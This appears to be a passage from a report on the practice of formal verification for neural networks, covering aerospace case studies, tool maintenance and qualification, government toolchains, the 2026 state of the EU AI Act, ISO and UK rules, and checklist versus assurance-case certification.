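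A proof about a neural network may not cover the software around it. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied software that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn it. The software estimates friction from a series of measurements, summarises the changes in histograms, and passes these to two networks with ten hidden units each. Because the networks are so small, Marabou always reached a verdict on them. But realistic disturbances such as noise, sensor drift and missing data affect the measurements, and no tool could compute which histograms they might produce. Longuet and colleagues could therefore prove the robustness of the two networks but not of the whole algorithm, which had not been designed with verification in mind. To prove a whole system robust, engineers have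 to choose verifiable components from the start.

Boxes of inputs also cause trouble in practice. If a network receives speed and altitude, a box includes combinations that the aircraft can never reach, and a verifier may fail on those. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes using the convex hull of the operating range, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains it. Leading verifiers can handle this shape directly.

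In 2023 Cofer suggested starting with two groups of networks. If a failure would have only minor effects, testing the network as a black box may be enough. If the network has a few simple inputs, full assurance should be possible even for the most critical functions. Large vision networks in critical roles belong to neither group, and he expected them to remain a challenge.

### What research code lacks

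Better algorithms would probably solve only part of the problem. Collins Aerospace (2026) lists scalability as an obstacle, but also a lack of commercially licensed and supported tools, interfaces designed for experts, and the skill needed to write properties and understand counterexamples.

Maintaining verifiers is a problem because doctoral students write much of the code and then leave. An aircraft may fly for thirty years, and its maker may have to repeat a proof after any change to the network. Alberti and colleagues noted that developers had already abandoned some verifiers by 2022. A commercial wrapper such as the one from MathWorks comes with technical support, but α,β-CROWN itself is still a research project.

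A verifier may also not support every layer in a network. For example, it may handle convolutions but not a recently added attention layer. The team then has to switch verifiers, change the network or leave part of it unverified, so it is better to check which layers the verifier supports before training.

Licences affect who can use a tool and on what terms. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* lists CAISAR under LGPL version 2, which allows commercial use but requires companies that distribute a modified version to share their changes. Some verifiers also depend on commercial optimisers that need their own licences. Open-source licences usually exclude any warranty, so developers have no obligation to fix bugs in time for a user's certification deadline.

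Regression tests, which NNV3 includes, repeat old checks after every change to show whether an update has broken something. NeuralSAT's wrong answers rose sharply between the 2025 and 2026 contests, which suggests why such tests matter. The problems had also changed, but a company that had installed the new version would still want to know which of its proofs were affected. Problem sets with known answers, such as SoundnessBench, are a natural basis for these tests.

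Qualification is the hardest requirement for a research group to meet. In aviation, a team that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it must show that the tool is fit for that use. The demands depend on the harm an error could do. A verifier meets a lower standard than a code generator because it can only miss a fault in the aircraft's software, whereas a code generator can introduce one. The verifier still needs written requirements, tests against them and version control. Qualification applies to one version of a tool in one use, which is a problem for research tools that change before every competition. Proof certificates would help a great deal because the team would only have to qualify the small program that checks them.

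### Public toolchains

Several governments have paid for collections of tools, with quite different aims.

| Toolchain | Purpose | Main components | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiance.ai (France) | trusted AI in industrial products | engineering methods and tools, including CAISAR for proofs | weld inspection at Renault |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | checking a system against governance principles | process checklist; tests of fairness, robustness and explanations | company pilots |
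| Moonshot (Singapore) | testing language-model applications | benchmarks and attack prompts | company pilots |
| Dioptra (US, NIST) | measuring the effect of attacks and defences | plug-in attacks, defences and metrics; experiment records | demonstrations on image classifiers |

Confiance.ai is the only one of the four with formal proof as a main component. It suits a manufacturer that controls its network and can write precise requirements. AI Verify suits a company that has to explain an ordinary classifier to customers or a regulator. Its report combines test results with answers about how the company works. Moonshot overlaps with Inspect, the UK harness described in the previous section. Dioptra is more suited to controlled experiments, since a researcher can vary one attack or defence at a time and others can repeat the experiment.

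There is little documented use of any of these tools. CEA-List lists three uses of CAISAR, two of which are standard research examples, ACAS Xu and handwritten digits. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in 2025 that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The pilot provides more evidence about demand for testing in general than about either toolkit.

An outside auditor often cannot use a verifier because, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes, formal verification needs full access to the architecture and weights. The paper proposes statistical certification instead. It also puts the practical limit of formal methods at a few thousand neurons. The contest results for VGG-16, a far larger image classifier, show that this limit is too low for some questions, but they do not solve the access problem.

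### What the rules require in late 2026

The main documents differ in whether they name a method or only a result:

| Document | Status | Method named? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | voluntary standard, 2023 | yes, formal methods for neural networks | how large a change to allow, and what counts as a pass |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | law, not yet applicable | no | what level of robustness is "appropriate" |
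| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary specification for road vehicles, 2024 | no single method | which evidence is enough |
| UK assurance roadmap | government policy, 2025 | no | almost everything technical |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is closest to the tools in the earlier sections. It describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of a neural network. A company can follow it correctly and still prove something useless, such as robustness within a tiny ε.

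Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It mentions backup systems as one way to make a system robust, and lists poisoned data and adversarial examples among the threats to address. It does not require a formal proof, a particular test or a numerical threshold. Other articles require technical documentation, including test procedures and results, and instructions for users that state the system's accuracy.

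These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. These European documents set out concrete steps for complying with such a law, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on them is continuing. Until they are published, each company has to decide what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend its decision.

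ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI. Under it, the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component, manages the training data, and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This comes close to requiring an assurance case. Aviation has no finished equivalent yet. In 2025, a joint European and American committee was still working on ED-324/ARP6983, its standard for machine learning (Longuet et al., 2025).

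The UK has concentrated on the people who check AI systems. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the British science and technology ministry, counts 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market and values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024. Firms that independently check other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of the market. The figures cover all kinds of assurance, so they don't show how many engineers use verifiers. BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation* explains that the government wants to certify or register professionals first, and perhaps certify processes and accredit firms later. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

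A consortium started work in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. The map could matter most for formal methods, because auditors often lack the model weights. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so the plan may change.

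### Certification by checklist

A checklist is cheap, and two auditors who use the same one should reach similar results. It also exposes omissions. For example, the requirements list in the MathWorks project shows that 49 of 186 properties have no proof. Detailed lists help most where experts are scarce, and techUK describes a shortage of people who combine technical, legal and ethical skills. A checklist also lets a company know in advance what it has to show about a product it wants to sell.

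The same project illustrates the objections. An auditor who insisted on all 186 properties would reject the networks largely for behaviour that experts consider acceptable, while one who accepted every item marked "implemented" would accept a justification with hardly any content. Both would have missed the strange island on the stability map, because it was not on the list. Developers will also train their networks to satisfy a list once they must pass it to sell a product, which makes passing weaker evidence.

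Some certificates assess how an organisation manages its AI, not the model itself. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against one such management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A well-run company can hold this certificate and still release a network that fails on foggy roads.

An assurance case avoids several of these problems because its writers have to explain why each result matters. But it takes more skill to write and much more to review, and its writers usually want to conclude that the system is acceptable. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork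 exercise.

Checklists therefore seem best suited to questions with a clear answer, such as whether the team repeated its proofs after retraining, or whether the verified file is the one installed on the aircraft. Deciding whether the proofs and tests together show that the system is safe requires judgement, and the reviewer should have enough time, access and independence to reject the system.
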